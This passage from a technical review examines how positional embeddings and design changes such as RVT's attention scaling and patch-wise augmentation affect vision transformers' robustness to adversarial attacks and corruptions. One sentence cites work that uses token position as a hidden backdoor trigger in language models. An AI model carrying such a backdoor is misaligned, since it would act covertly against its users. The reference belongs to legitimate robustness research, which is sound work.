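*Conditional Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced the input-conditioned embedding, which, unlike the other types, depends on the contents of the image. The model computes this embedding by running a small depthwise convolution over the grid of tokens, then adds it to the tokens. The embedding can encode position because the convolution pads the edges of the grid with zeros, so tokens near a border give different results from tokens in the middle.

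Rotary embeddings, which many recent models use, turn the queries and keys. The network splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the patch's row or column. If a query in row $m$ turns by $m\theta$ and a key in row $n$ by $n\theta$, their dot product is

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)^{\top}(R_{n\theta}\,k) = q^{\top}R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k,$$

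which depends on position only through the offset $n-m$. In a typical ViT-B, a model the size of DeiT-B, each head has 32 such pairs, 16 for rows and 16 for columns. The values don't turn, so position affects only the attention weights. The rotation happens again in every block, whereas DeiT adds its embedding once.

### Removing or replacing the embedding

The results for DeiT-Ti are below. Mao and colleagues did not test a rotary embedding. All figures except mCE are percentages.

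| Positional embedding | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE | ImageNet-R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 15.8 | 3.6 | 82.4 | 24.3 | 12.0 |
| Learned absolute (DeiT-Ti) | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 | 32.6 | 20.3 |
| Sinusoidal | 72.0 | 21.9 | 5.9 | 71.9 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Learned relative | 71.8 | 22.3 | 6.1 | 71.6 | 32.5 | 18.6 |
| Input-conditioned | 72.4 | 21.5 | 5.3 | 72.5 | 31.0 | 18.0 |

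Removing the positional embedding lowers clean accuracy by 3.9 points and FGSM accuracy by 6.5 points, and FGSM retention falls from 30.9% to 23.1%. Any weaker classifier would show some of this decline. Two earlier variants have nearly the same clean accuracy as the model without the embedding. Under attack, the single-head variant does only slightly better than that model, but the window-attention variant does much better. Removing the embedding therefore probably reduces adversarial robustness, though we can't tell from these comparisons by how much.

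The effect on sketches is clearer. The one-head and window variants score 15.9% and 16.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 12.0% for the model without position, and the gap on ImageNet-R is about as large. A sketch has little colour or texture, so a network has to recognize it mostly from how its lines fit together, and treating the image as an unordered set of patches loses much of that information. Mao and colleagues also conclude that position is critical for learning features based on shape.

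The choice between the four types matters much less. Their FGSM scores span 0.8 points, their PGD scores 0.9 and their mCE 1.4, with one training run each. Mao and colleagues single out the input-conditioned embedding as fragile because it changes easily with the input, and they give this as a reason for designing their own replacement, position-aware attention scaling. The input-conditioned embedding has the highest clean accuracy of the four and the lowest accuracy under both attacks, which fits their explanation, but the margins are small.

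The input-conditioned embedding is also much the same operation as the convolution that helped so much inside the MLP, but using it in place of the positional embedding brings no such gain. One difference is that the embedding normally runs once, near the input, while the MLP convolution runs in every block. The MLP convolution probably contributes more than positional information.

Fuller and colleagues compared more types of positional embedding in a larger model, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet for 150 epochs. They trained the model with each type under eight combinations of data augmentation, learning rate and weight decay, which gives some idea of how much the results vary. The table shows the averages. Accuracy under attack is top-5, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores, so retention rates can't be calculated from the table. The factorized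 embedding adds one learned vector for the row and one for the column, and the Fourier embedding uses a small network to compute its vectors from the coordinates.

| Positional embedding | Clean, top-1 | FGSM 1/255, top-5 | FGSM 3/255, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 77.4 | 54.4 | 41.4 |
| Sinusoidal | 77.4 | 55.2 | 41.6 |
| Factorized | 77.3 | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| Fourier | 77.4 | 54.7 | 41.9 |
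| Learned relative | 77.3 | 53.4 | 40.2 |
| Distance penalty | 77.3 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| Rotary | 78.4 | 57.2 | 43.8 |
| LookHere, 180° view | 80.0 | 62.6 | 49.1 |

The first seven types are within four points of each other at both epsilons. The training settings matter at least as much, since the best run for a given type beats that type's average by 3.4 to 6.5 points at 1/255. Rotary embeddings score slightly higher than the other six under attack and on clean images. Their best run also scores highest of the seven on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

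The last row is LookHere, Fuller and colleagues' own method, and its lead is too large to be explained by training settings. LookHere gives eight of the twelve heads in each block a fixed direction, such as up or left, and stops them from attending to anything outside that field of view. Within the field of view, it lowers the attention score as distance grows. The distance-penalty row is the same method without the directions, so the directions account for a gain of about nine points at both epsilons. Fuller and colleagues suggest that heads restricted to different directions behave like a more varied ensemble, and they measured greater diversity between heads. The gain may therefore come more from heads attending to different regions than from better information about position.

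The LookHere results also count against the conclusion Mao and colleagues drew from window attention, that restricting attention to part of the image harms robustness. Most LookHere heads attend to half the image or less, yet the model is more accurate under FGSM than any model in the comparison with unrestricted heads. However, FGSM is the only attack in the comparison, and a single-step attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

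### Shuffling the patches

Removing the positional embedding removes both the positional signal and some learned weights. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, separates the two effects by keeping the embedding and shuffling the patches. Mannes trained ViT-S models, which have about 22 million parameters, from scratch for 60 epochs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The models used learned absolute, sinusoidal, rotary or no positional embeddings, with four random seeds for each.

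A fifth set of models had learned absolute embeddings, but training shuffled the patch tokens into a new random order at every step while the embeddings stayed in place. Each embedding was paired with a patch from a different part of the image each time, so the network could not learn which position it represented.

To see whether a network represents position internally, Mannes measures whether patches that are close in the image have similar tokens. For each pair of tokens, $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors, and $D_{ij}$ is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. The spatial similarity distance correlation is

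$$\mathrm{SSDC} = \rho\left(\{S_{ij}\},\{-D_{ij}\}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs. A value near 1 means that closer patches are consistently more similar.

The raw correlation with grid distance is weak evidence of a positional signal, because neighbouring patches in a photograph tend to look alike anyway. Even an untrained network with no positional embedding scores 0.57 to 0.64. Mannes therefore also shuffled the patches at test time while leaving the positional signals in order, so any remaining correlation has to come from the positional signal.

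Under this test, the correlation fell to about zero in every layer of the models without positional embeddings and of those trained on shuffled patches. It remained in the other three models, where it peaked within the first few layers for absolute and sinusoidal embeddings but kept increasing with depth for rotary embeddings.

Mannes then tested the models under JPEG compression at quality 5, which leaves heavy block artifacts, and under Gaussian blur. The last two columns give the share of clean accuracy each model lost, which is one minus the retention rate. Multiplying clean accuracy by the retention rate gives the accuracy under JPEG.

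| Positional embedding | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under JPEG (%) | Share lost, JPEG | Share lost, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 69.0 | 48.4 | 0.299 | 0.147 |
| Learned absolute | 64.1 | 36.2 | 0.435 | 0.184 |
| Sinusoidal | 65.7 | 37.1 | 0.435 | 0.208 |
| None | 56.8 | 20.1 | 0.646 | 0.298 |
| Learned absolute, shuffled in training | 56.0 | 20.7 | 0.630 | 0.243 |

The paper's main text rounds the JPEG losses in the last two rows to about 0.66. The JPEG differences are far larger than the variation between seeds. They also appear in raw accuracy, where the model without embeddings loses 37 points and the rotary model loses 21.

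Training on shuffled patches removes nearly all of the benefit of positional embeddings under JPEG compression. This rules out that the embeddings help merely by adding weights or making the tokens more varied. Under blur, though, the shuffled models lose less than those with no embedding, so embeddings seem to help there even when they carry no usable information about location.

Mannes concludes that a stable positional signal matters more than its form, but the form also had a substantial effect. Adding a learned absolute embedding lowered the JPEG loss by 0.21, and replacing it with a rotary one lowered the loss by another 0.14. Rotary embeddings also raised clean accuracy by about five points in these models, compared with one point in Fuller and colleagues' larger ones. Part of the rotary advantage may therefore be specific to small models and short training.

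Mannes also multiplied the trained models' learned absolute embeddings by a factor $\alpha$ at test time, leaving the models otherwise unchanged. The middle column below shows how much SSDC rises across the first block when the patches are shuffled, which measures how strongly the network uses the positional signal. The right-hand column again shows the share of accuracy lost, apparently under JPEG, since the figure for $\alpha = 1$ matches the earlier JPEG result.

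| $\alpha$ | Rise in SSDC | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.434 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.478 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.560 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.598 |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.627 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.652 |

Most of the extra loss appears while the spatial structure is disappearing, and little appears afterwards. Sinusoidal embeddings show the same pattern more gradually, though only one seed was tested. This suggests that losing spatial structure may make the network less robust, but the network was trained with full-strength embeddings, and running it at half strength could by itself make it fragile. Mannes acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the loss of spatial structure from the weaker signal.

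The study covers one small architecture, 100 classes and two corruptions, but no adversarial attacks. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) extended the internal analysis to larger pretrained models, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time. In a standard ViT-B with absolute embeddings, about 20 of 3,840 features held most of the spatial structure, each covering a band of rows or columns.

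Moving these features between patches of the same image, without changing the pixels, reduced clean accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than a control that took the features from the same position in another image. Networks trained with positional information therefore come to rely heavily on it for ImageNet classification. A model trained without a positional embedding loses only about four points, because it learns to use other cues.

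Rotary models do not store position in the tokens in this way. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in only the first six blocks, the later blocks rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure. Absolute models could not do this because they add position only at the input. This might explain why rotary models are more robust to heavy compression, since every block receives a fresh positional signal even if compression has disrupted the output of earlier blocks. The follow-up did not test corrupted images, so this remains a guess.

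### A bound that points the other way

He and Xing (2026) argue in *Impact of Positional Encoding* that a trainable positional embedding makes a transformer more vulnerable. They study a transformer with one layer and one attention head that performs regression from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Each prompt contains $t$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_q$, whose output the model has to predict. The outputs follow $y = \mu^{\top}x$, where the hidden vector $\mu$ is fixed within a prompt but differs between prompts.

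He and Xing study the generalization gap, which is the error on new prompts minus the error on the training prompts. They limit it with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random labels. A family that can fit noise can also memorize its training set, so higher complexity permits a larger gap. For $m$ training prompts and inputs with $d$ entries, their bound has the form

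$$\text{complexity} \;\lesssim\; \frac{A\sqrt{\log(t/r)}}{\sqrt{mt}} + \frac{C\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

$A$ combines constants that depend on the model, and $r$ is another constant. The second term appears only when the model has a trainable positional embedding, and $C$ limits how far that embedding can shift the model's solution. Adding examples to each prompt shrinks the first term but not the second.

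An attack increases the second term to $C(\sqrt{d}+\varepsilon)/\sqrt{m}$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the overall length of the change to the prompt, so it isn't comparable with the epsilons for images. The attack also increases the first term and multiplies the whole bound by another factor. He and Xing take the extra $C\varepsilon/\sqrt{m}$ as a sign that an attack makes the embedding more harmful.

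A simulation tested this with $d = 5$, 309 training prompts and six random seeds. Without an attack, the gap at all ten prompt lengths was larger with a trainable embedding than with no embedding, for example 2.01 against 1.61 with six examples and 0.81 against 0.68 with thirty. Rotary embeddings, which have no trainable parameters, mostly gave gaps close to those of the model with no embedding. The trainable embedding also widened the gap under a 40-step PGD attack with $\varepsilon = 0.02$. At that strength, however, the extra term raises the embedding's part of the bound by under 1%, since $\sqrt{5}$ is about 2.24. The simulation therefore gives stronger support to the claim that trainable embeddings widen the gap than to the claim that attacks magnify this effect.

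These results are consistent with the image results, mainly because the order of the examples is irrelevant to the regression task, while the arrangement of patches in an image carries useful information. He and Xing note that the correct solution to the regression task is the same however the prompt is arranged. A positional embedding therefore gives the model no useful information and one more thing to overfit.

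He and Xing obtain the bound for a model with a positional embedding by adding a term to the bound for a model without one, so it could only come out looser. The bound is also an upper limit, so a looser bound doesn't by itself mean a larger gap. Nor does a smaller gap mean higher robust accuracy. A model with 60% error in training and 62% on new data has a smaller gap than one with 20% and 30%, but it is much worse. DeiT-Ti without positional embeddings could easily have a smaller gap and still get more attacked images wrong.

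ImageNet is also much larger, with about 1.3 million images instead of 309 prompts. The harm from the embedding is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples, so if the same rule held for ImageNet, the harm would be about 65 times smaller. Mao and colleagues' results show no sign of it. The learned absolute embedding does slightly better than the fixed sinusoidal one under both FGSM and PGD, although only the learned one has extra weights to overfit.

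### Attacks on position and adversarial training

An attacker who can change only pixels cannot edit a learned positional embedding, because it is part of the network's weights, but may be able to imitate one. In a model with absolute embeddings, the first block receives only the sum of the pixel vector and the positional vector, so a change to the pixels could push a token towards the features that mark another row or column. Rotary embeddings use fixed angles that pixels can't alter, although the attacker can still change the queries and keys that the angles rotate. Mannes and colleagues' swaps show that imitating another position could do severe damage, but they edited the features directly. It is unclear whether changing pixels by a few brightness levels could alter the features enough to cause such damage.

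Some work treats the positional signal itself as a target. *PE Attack* (2024) reports experiments in several fields, including language processing and computer vision, and suggests that the weakness of positional embeddings may be universal and transferable. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses position as the hidden trigger for a backdoor in language models.

*AdPE* (2023) uses perturbed positions for training instead. During pretraining, in which the network learns to fill in masked parts of an image, an inner step looks for the small change $a$ to the positional embeddings $p$ that makes the task hardest:

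$$\min_{\theta,\,p}\;\max_{\|a\|<\epsilon}\; L(p + a;\,\theta).$$

This method has the same form as adversarial training but perturbs the positions instead of the pixels. Its aim is to learn better features, so it doesn't show how well the trained model would resist an attack on its input.

There appears to be no published comparison of positional embeddings in adversarially trained vision transformers, or under AutoAttack. The small differences between embedding types in DeiT-Ti are weak evidence of what such a comparison would find, since another component, the convolutional patch embedding, mattered more in Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained network than in DeiT-Ti.

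## The Robust Vision Transformer and position-aware attention scaling

Mao and colleagues combined the parts that did well in their DeiT-Ti experiments into the Robust Vision Transformer (RVT). They added two techniques of their own. Position-aware attention scaling changes how self-attention uses position, and patch-wise augmentation changes the training images. RVT comes in sizes Ti, S and B, and each needs about as much computation per image as the DeiT of the same size.

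### Five changes to DeiT

RVT-Ti differs from DeiT-Ti in five ways:

- Two convolutions with a pooling layer between them produce the 14 by 14 grid of tokens, instead of a separate linear map for each patch.
- Each block has six attention heads with 32 features each, instead of three with 64.
- The last two of the twelve blocks work on a coarser 7 by 7 grid, with twice as many features per token and twice as many heads.
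- The MLP in every block contains a 3 by 3 depthwise convolution.
- The classifier receives the average of the patch tokens instead of a class token.

The larger RVT models include fewer of the five changes. In *robust_models.py*, a copy of the RVT code that another project extended, RVT-S and RVT-B keep all twelve blocks on one grid and have the same number of heads as DeiT-S and DeiT-B, so RVT-S has only three of the changes. RVT-B has only two because it also omits the convolution inside the MLP, the change that helped DeiT-Ti most.

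The code also differs from DeiT by adding three batch normalization layers wherever it puts a convolution inside the MLP. These layers rescale each feature using its average and spread over a batch of images. Unlike DeiT, the code adds no positional embedding to the tokens. The basic RVT models can still get information about position from the zeros that the convolutions place around the border of the grid, as the input-conditioned embedding does.

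### Results beside DeiT

Mao and colleagues tested RVT after standard training, with the same attacks as before. All figures except mCE are percentages.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 |
| RVT-Ti | 78.4 | 34.8 | 11.7 | 58.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| RVT-S | 81.7 | 51.3 | 26.2 | 50.1 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 46.4 | 21.3 | 48.5 |
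| RVT-B | 82.5 | 52.3 | 27.4 | 47.3 |

RVT does better than DeiT on every measure at every size. Part of RVT-Ti's lead comes from its higher clean accuracy, and its wider final blocks give it about 50% more weights than DeiT-Ti, though the two models use the same amount of computation. RVT-S is a fairer test because it has the same depth, width and number of heads as DeiT-S and almost the same number of weights. Its accuracy is only 1.8 points higher on clean images, but 10.6 points higher under FGSM and 9.5 points higher under PGD. RVT-S keeps 32.1% of its clean accuracy under PGD, compared with 20.9% for DeiT-S.

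RVT-S and DeiT-B are useful to compare because their clean accuracies differ by only 0.3 points. RVT-S is about five points more accurate under both attacks, with roughly a quarter of the weights, but DeiT-B has the better mCE (48.5 against 50.1). Making a plain DeiT larger is therefore at least as effective against corruptions as redesigning it, but less effective against these two attacks. Both models use ordinary self-attention in every block, so the difference under attack must come from something else.

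The combined gain from the five changes differs from the sum of their individual gains. Mao and colleagues measured the gain from each change separately in DeiT-Ti, and the table below compares the sum of those gains with the gain from DeiT-Ti to RVT-Ti. For mCE, a gain is a reduction.

| | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the five separate gains | 7.1 | 20.9 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
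| Gain from DeiT-Ti to RVT-Ti | 6.2 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 12.9 |

Combining the changes preserves most of the gain in clean accuracy and corruption robustness, but only about a third of the PGD gain. RVT-Ti reaches 11.7% under PGD, no better than DeiT-Ti with only the convolution inside the MLP (12.7%) or only average pooling (12.0%). Perhaps these two changes fix the same weakness, so adding the second helps little. The missing positional embedding could also have reduced robustness somewhat. Removing one component at a time from the finished RVT would help to settle this, since the separate DeiT-Ti experiments can't show how the parts interact.

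### How position-aware attention scaling works

Ordinary attention divides every score by the same number, $\sqrt{d}$. Position-aware attention scaling gives each pair of positions a factor of its own:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(QK^{\top} * \frac{W_p}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The asterisk stands for multiplication entry by entry, not for a matrix product. $W_p$ is a learned matrix with one row and one column for each token. Write $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ for the ordinary score between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $w_{ij}$ for the matching entry of $W_p$. With 196 tokens, token $i$ then gives token $j$ the weight

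$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij}s_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{196}\exp(w_{ik}s_{ik})},$$

and the output for token $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, as before. If every $w_{ij}$ is 1, this is ordinary attention. In the code, each factor is the sigmoid of a learned number, which always lies between 0 and 1. The factors can therefore shrink scores but can't enlarge them or change their sign.

$W_p$ is fixed after training, so unlike the input-conditioned embedding, it doesn't change when an attacker changes the pixels. But it multiplies scores that depend on the image, so the attention weights still depend on the image.

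A more common way to put position into attention is to add a learned bias $b_{ij}$ to each score. Swin does this. The two methods affect the exponential inside softmax differently:

$$\exp(s_{ij}+b_{ij}) = e^{b_{ij}}\,e^{s_{ij}}, \qquad \exp(w_{ij}s_{ij}) = \left(e^{s_{ij}}\right)^{w_{ij}}.$$

A bias multiplies the exponential by a fixed amount, whatever the two patches contain. A bias of −3, for example, reduces it to about 5% of its previous value. The effect of a scaling factor depends on the score. A factor of 0.1 cuts the exponential from 54.6 to 1.5 if the score is 4, has no effect if the score is 0, and raises it from 0.14 to 0.82 if the score is −2.

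RVT has no class token, so position-aware attention scaling adds 196 × 196 = 38,416 weights to each head. This is slightly more than the whole positional embedding of DeiT-Ti, which has 197 × 192 = 37,824 weights and is used for all twelve blocks. A bias shared by all pairs with the same offset would need only 27 × 27 = 729 weights per head, since row and column offsets each range from −13 to 13.

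RVT-Ti uses scaling in the ten blocks on the 14 by 14 grid, with six heads each. The 60 scaling matrices, one per head, hold about 2.3 million factors, which adds roughly 27% to the model's 8.6 million weights. The extra computation is negligible because each score needs only one more multiplication. The matrices fit only a 14 by 14 grid, so a larger image would need new factors or a way to resize the old matrices.

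The code for the larger models applies scaling only in the first five blocks, which may explain a discrepancy in the reported size of RVT-B. Mao and colleagues report 91.8 million weights, but Xu, Zhang and Süsstrunk (2024), in *AdaNCA*, which uses RVT as a baseline, counted 88.5 million in the released code. Scaling in the other seven blocks would add 7 × 12 × 38,416 factors, or about 3.2 million, which is close to the difference. The published model probably used scaling in all twelve blocks.

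### Is it a soft mask?

Mao and colleagues describe $W_p$ as a soft mask that can suppress unhelpful connections between positions. A mask should push a token's attention weight towards zero, but whether scaling by $W_p$ does so depends on the token's score.

Suppose a token has scores of 4, 4 and −2 with three other tokens. Ordinary attention gives them weights of 49.9%, 49.9% and 0.12%. If $W_p$ is meant to suppress the second and third tokens and has factors of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the scaled scores are 4, 0.4 and −0.2.

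| Token | Score | Weight before | Factor | Scaled score | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 49.9% | 1 | 4 | 95.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 49.9% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6% |
| 3 | −2 | 0.12% | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.4% |

The second token's weight falls as intended, but the third token's weight rises more than tenfold. Multiplying a score by a small factor moves it towards zero, so negative scores rise. Masking a token requires moving its score towards minus infinity, because a score of zero still contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax sum.

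These contributions matter more with 196 tokens than with three. Suppose one token has a score of 4 and a factor of 1, while the other 195 have factors close to zero. The one token gets a weight of 54.6/(54.6 + 195), or about 22%, and the tokens that were meant to be masked share the other 78%. The one token would need a score of about 8.2 to get 95%. If the other 195 scores started at zero and were given a bias of −10 instead, those tokens would share under 0.02%. If all the factors in a row are near zero, the token that row belongs to takes nearly a plain average of the whole image.

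Small factors have another effect that could help under attack. If an attacker changes a score, the scaled score changes by only $w_{ij}$ times as much. Suppose the attacker raises the third score in the example from −2 to 8. With the factors, the third token's weight grows from 1.4% to only 3.8%. With biases of 0, −3 and −3, it would grow from about 0.01% to 72%, because a bias only raises the score a token needs to receive most of the attention.

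$W_p$ is therefore more like a damper than a mask. It limits how strongly the contents of two patches can affect the attention between them, but it lets irrelevant patches keep some weight. An attacker can still exploit patch pairs whose factors are near 1, or change the values that attention averages.

Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) report in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions* that RVT's accuracy still drops by more than 15% on corrupted images, such as those with Gaussian noise. They trained models to keep their features stable under patch corruptions chosen to disturb those features, which made the attention layers more stable and improved robustness. RVT's drop in accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of $W_p$, so it can't show whether the damping helps.

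In their own, more direct comparison, Mao and colleagues put either scaling or a learned positional embedding into the same blocks. FGSM accuracy was only about 0.2 to 0.6 points higher with scaling, and differences this small between single training runs could easily be chance. The result does suggest that scaling can replace a positional embedding without harming robustness, which makes sense because $W_p$ differs between pairs of positions and so gives the network positional information.

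### Patch-wise augmentation

Data augmentation randomly changes the training images to make them more varied. The usual methods transform the whole image, for example by flipping it or cropping and enlarging part of it. Mao and colleagues keep these and then randomly change individual patches. The patch-level changes are a crop resized to fill the patch, a horizontal flip and Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to each colour value.

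Augmenting the whole image at once keeps neighbouring patches consistent. Patch-wise augmentation changes each patch separately, so one patch may be noisy while the next is clean, or a line may no longer continue across their border. Mao and colleagues reason that a vision transformer relies on the relations between patches as well as their contents, and that it should be trained on varied examples of both.

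In the code, "plus" refers to the RVT models with position-aware attention scaling, which Mao and colleagues also train with patch-wise augmentation.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-Ti | 78.4 | 34.8 | 11.7 | 58.2 |
| RVT-Ti-plus | 79.2 | 42.7 | 18.9 | 57.0 |
| RVT-S | 81.7 | 51.3 | 26.2 | 50.1 |
| RVT-S-plus | 81.9 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 49.4 |
| RVT-B | 82.5 | 52.3 | 27.4 | 47.3 |
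| RVT-B-plus | 82.7 | 53.0 | 29.9 | 46.8 |

FGSM accuracy rises by 7.9 points in the smallest model. If scaling contributes at most 0.6 points, as in the direct comparison, augmentation accounts for at least 7.3. PGD accuracy rises by a similar amount, 7.2 points, so the gain isn't limited to the one-step attack. Clean accuracy rises by only 0.8 points, which can't explain much of the gain in robustness.

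The gains are much smaller in the larger models. RVT-S-plus gains 0.5 points under FGSM and 2.0 under PGD, and RVT-B-plus gains 0.7 and 2.5. It isn't clear why the small network benefits so much more, especially since large networks usually benefit more from extra augmentation. The RVT-Ti-plus result is therefore not a reliable way to predict how either technique would perform at other sizes.

Patch-wise noise might help against attacks by training the network to give the same answer when individual patches change slightly. It improves mCE by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, even though Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Training on altered patches seems to help the small model more against the 1/255 attacks than against heavy noise, blur or fog.

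The augmentation also takes a lot of compute. Xu and colleagues needed 400 hours on four Nvidia A100 processors to train RVT-B with their own module added, compared with 100 to 180 hours for three other base-size transformers with the same module. They attribute the difference to patch-wise augmentation.

The basic RVT models are better for comparing RVT's architecture with DeiT's, because the plus models also differ from DeiT in their training images.

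### Stronger attacks and larger epsilons

Mao and colleagues did not test RVT against AutoAttack, at epsilons above 1/255 or after adversarial training. Xu and colleagues later filled part of this gap by comparing RVT-B-plus with three other transformers after standard training. Of these, Swin-B uses window attention, ConViT-B lets each attention head learn how much to behave like a convolution, and FAN-B is a fully attentional network designed for robustness, here with a convolutional front end.

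They used PGD, two self-adjusting versions of PGD from AutoAttack (APGD-CE and APGD-DLR), and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), an older method that searches for a small change that makes a wrong class score higher than the right one. APGD-CE uses the usual cross-entropy loss, while APGD-DLR uses a loss that doesn't change when the class scores are rescaled. All three PGD attacks used five steps and an epsilon of 1/255.

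| Model | Clean | PGD | CW | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-B-plus | 82.7 | 29.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 21.9 | 46.8 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 | 21.3 | 13.4 | 23.1 | 15.6 | 54.3 |
| ConViT-B | 82.4 | 21.2 | 8.9 | 20.3 | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| FAN-B | 83.9 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 46.1 |

RVT-B-plus is the most robust of the four models under every attack, but ordinary PGD makes all four look more robust than they are. Under APGD-DLR, RVT's accuracy falls to 21.9%, and its lead over ConViT shrinks from 8.7 points to 5.0. RVT's results under the last three attacks come from weights pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22K dataset, because Xu and colleagues couldn't find the weights trained on ImageNet-1K alone. The ImageNet-22K version scored 30.5% under PGD, compared with the published 29.9%, so its other scores may also be slightly too high.

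RVT has no comparable advantage on corruptions. ConViT-B matches its mCE, and FAN-B does a little better with just over half as many weights. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* modifies RVT with adjustable token averaging and an extra term in the training loss. These changes improve its mCE from 46.8 to 44.7 but lower its accuracy under APGD-DLR from 21.9% to 17.7%.

Xu and colleagues also ran the full AutoAttack on smaller models trained on ImageNet-100. Under attack, RVT-S-plus had 29.8% accuracy, compared with 18.7% for a small FAN and 10.6% for the small Swin-T. The attack settings were the same for all three models, and their clean accuracies were within a point of each other. Adding one more layer to RVT raised its accuracy under attack to 32.1%.

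They used a larger epsilon, 6/255, only for Square Attack, and allowed it 1,000 queries per image instead of AutoAttack's usual 5,000. RVT scored 33.1%, FAN 29.4% and Swin 16.2%. Square Attack needs no gradients, so RVT's lead over Swin can't come only from gradients that are hard to follow. RVT's lead over FAN is much smaller here than under AutoAttack. Because this attack was limited, RVT might not withstand a strong one at 6/255.

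None of these comparisons includes DeiT, so they don't show how much of RVT's lead over DeiT would remain under AutoAttack. That lead might shrink because RVT starts with convolutions, and convolutional features can lower accuracy much more under AutoAttack than under PGD. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* compared a plain ViT-B with one that takes its input features from a ResNet, at an epsilon of 0.001 (about a quarter of 1/255). The ResNet features lowered accuracy from 48.9% to 45.5% under 40-step PGD, and from 39.8% to 27.7% under AutoAttack. However, RVT's two convolutions are a much smaller addition than a ResNet, and RVT held up well on ImageNet-100.

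Nobody seems to have published results for an adversarially trained RVT, at 4/255 or any other epsilon. Singh and colleagues showed that one of its components, a convolutional patch embedding, helps in an adversarially trained vision transformer. Most of RVT's advantage over DeiT-S probably comes from average pooling and the convolution inside the MLP, the two changes with the largest effects in DeiT-Ti. The RVT experiments don't show whether either change helps an adversarially trained model.

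## Self-attention as a noise filter, and fully attentional networks

Most of the changes in RVT leave self-attention as it is, but Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, give it a larger role. They argue that self-attention groups similar tokens, and that noise fades from block to block as the groups form. They also apply attention to the channels, the individual features within each token, and call the resulting models fully attentional networks (FANs).

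ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers but has no self-attention, was about as robust to corruption as vision transformers. This result cast doubt on the idea that self-attention explains their robustness, so Zhou and colleagues wanted to know what self-attention contributes.

### How averaging can remove noise

Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of value vectors. Suppose that every value carries independent random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and that the noise doesn't affect the attention weights. The noise in token $i$'s output then has variance

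$$\sigma^2\sum_j a_{ij}^2,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. If a token spreads its attention equally over 49 patches, the sum is 1/49, and the typical size of the noise falls to a seventh. If a single patch gets 90% of the weight, at least 90% of the noise gets through.

Averaging patches reduces noise, but a plain average also blurs the image because it mixes patches of dog with patches of grass. Attention can give most of its weight to patches with similar content, so a patch of sky draws mainly on other patches of sky. Non-local means, an older method for removing noise from photographs, works in much the same way, and *Transformer Meets Twicing* (2025) builds on a formal equivalence between the two. But noise also disturbs the queries and keys, so attention may give too much weight to the wrong patches.

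### Measuring groups and noise

Zhou and colleagues measure grouping with spectral clustering, a method that finds groups from the similarities between items. They take the tokens $z_1,\dots,z_n$ after each block, compute the matrix $S_{ij}=z_i^{\top}z_j$, and count its eigenvalues above a small threshold. Suppose there are four tokens of length 1, consisting of two identical pairs at right angles to each other. Then

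$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the two large ones correspond to the two groups. If all four tokens were identical, the eigenvalues would be 4, 0, 0 and 0.

In a ViT-S, the number of significant eigenvalues falls over the middle blocks, so the tokens are becoming more alike. This doesn't show that they are forming groups, because the count measures how many independent directions the tokens occupy. For example, 196 tokens pointing in different directions within one plane would produce only two non-zero eigenvalues. Zhou and colleagues' pictures of the clusters in a FAN are better evidence of grouping, since the object stands out more clearly from its background in later blocks.

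They also fed Gaussian noise into the networks and measured its effect on the features after each block. In ViT-S, the effect shrank over the same middle blocks where the eigenvalue count fell. A small FAN showed the same pattern more strongly. In a ResNet-50, the effect shrank where the network downsamples but hardly changed over the ordinary convolutional blocks. It also shrank less overall.

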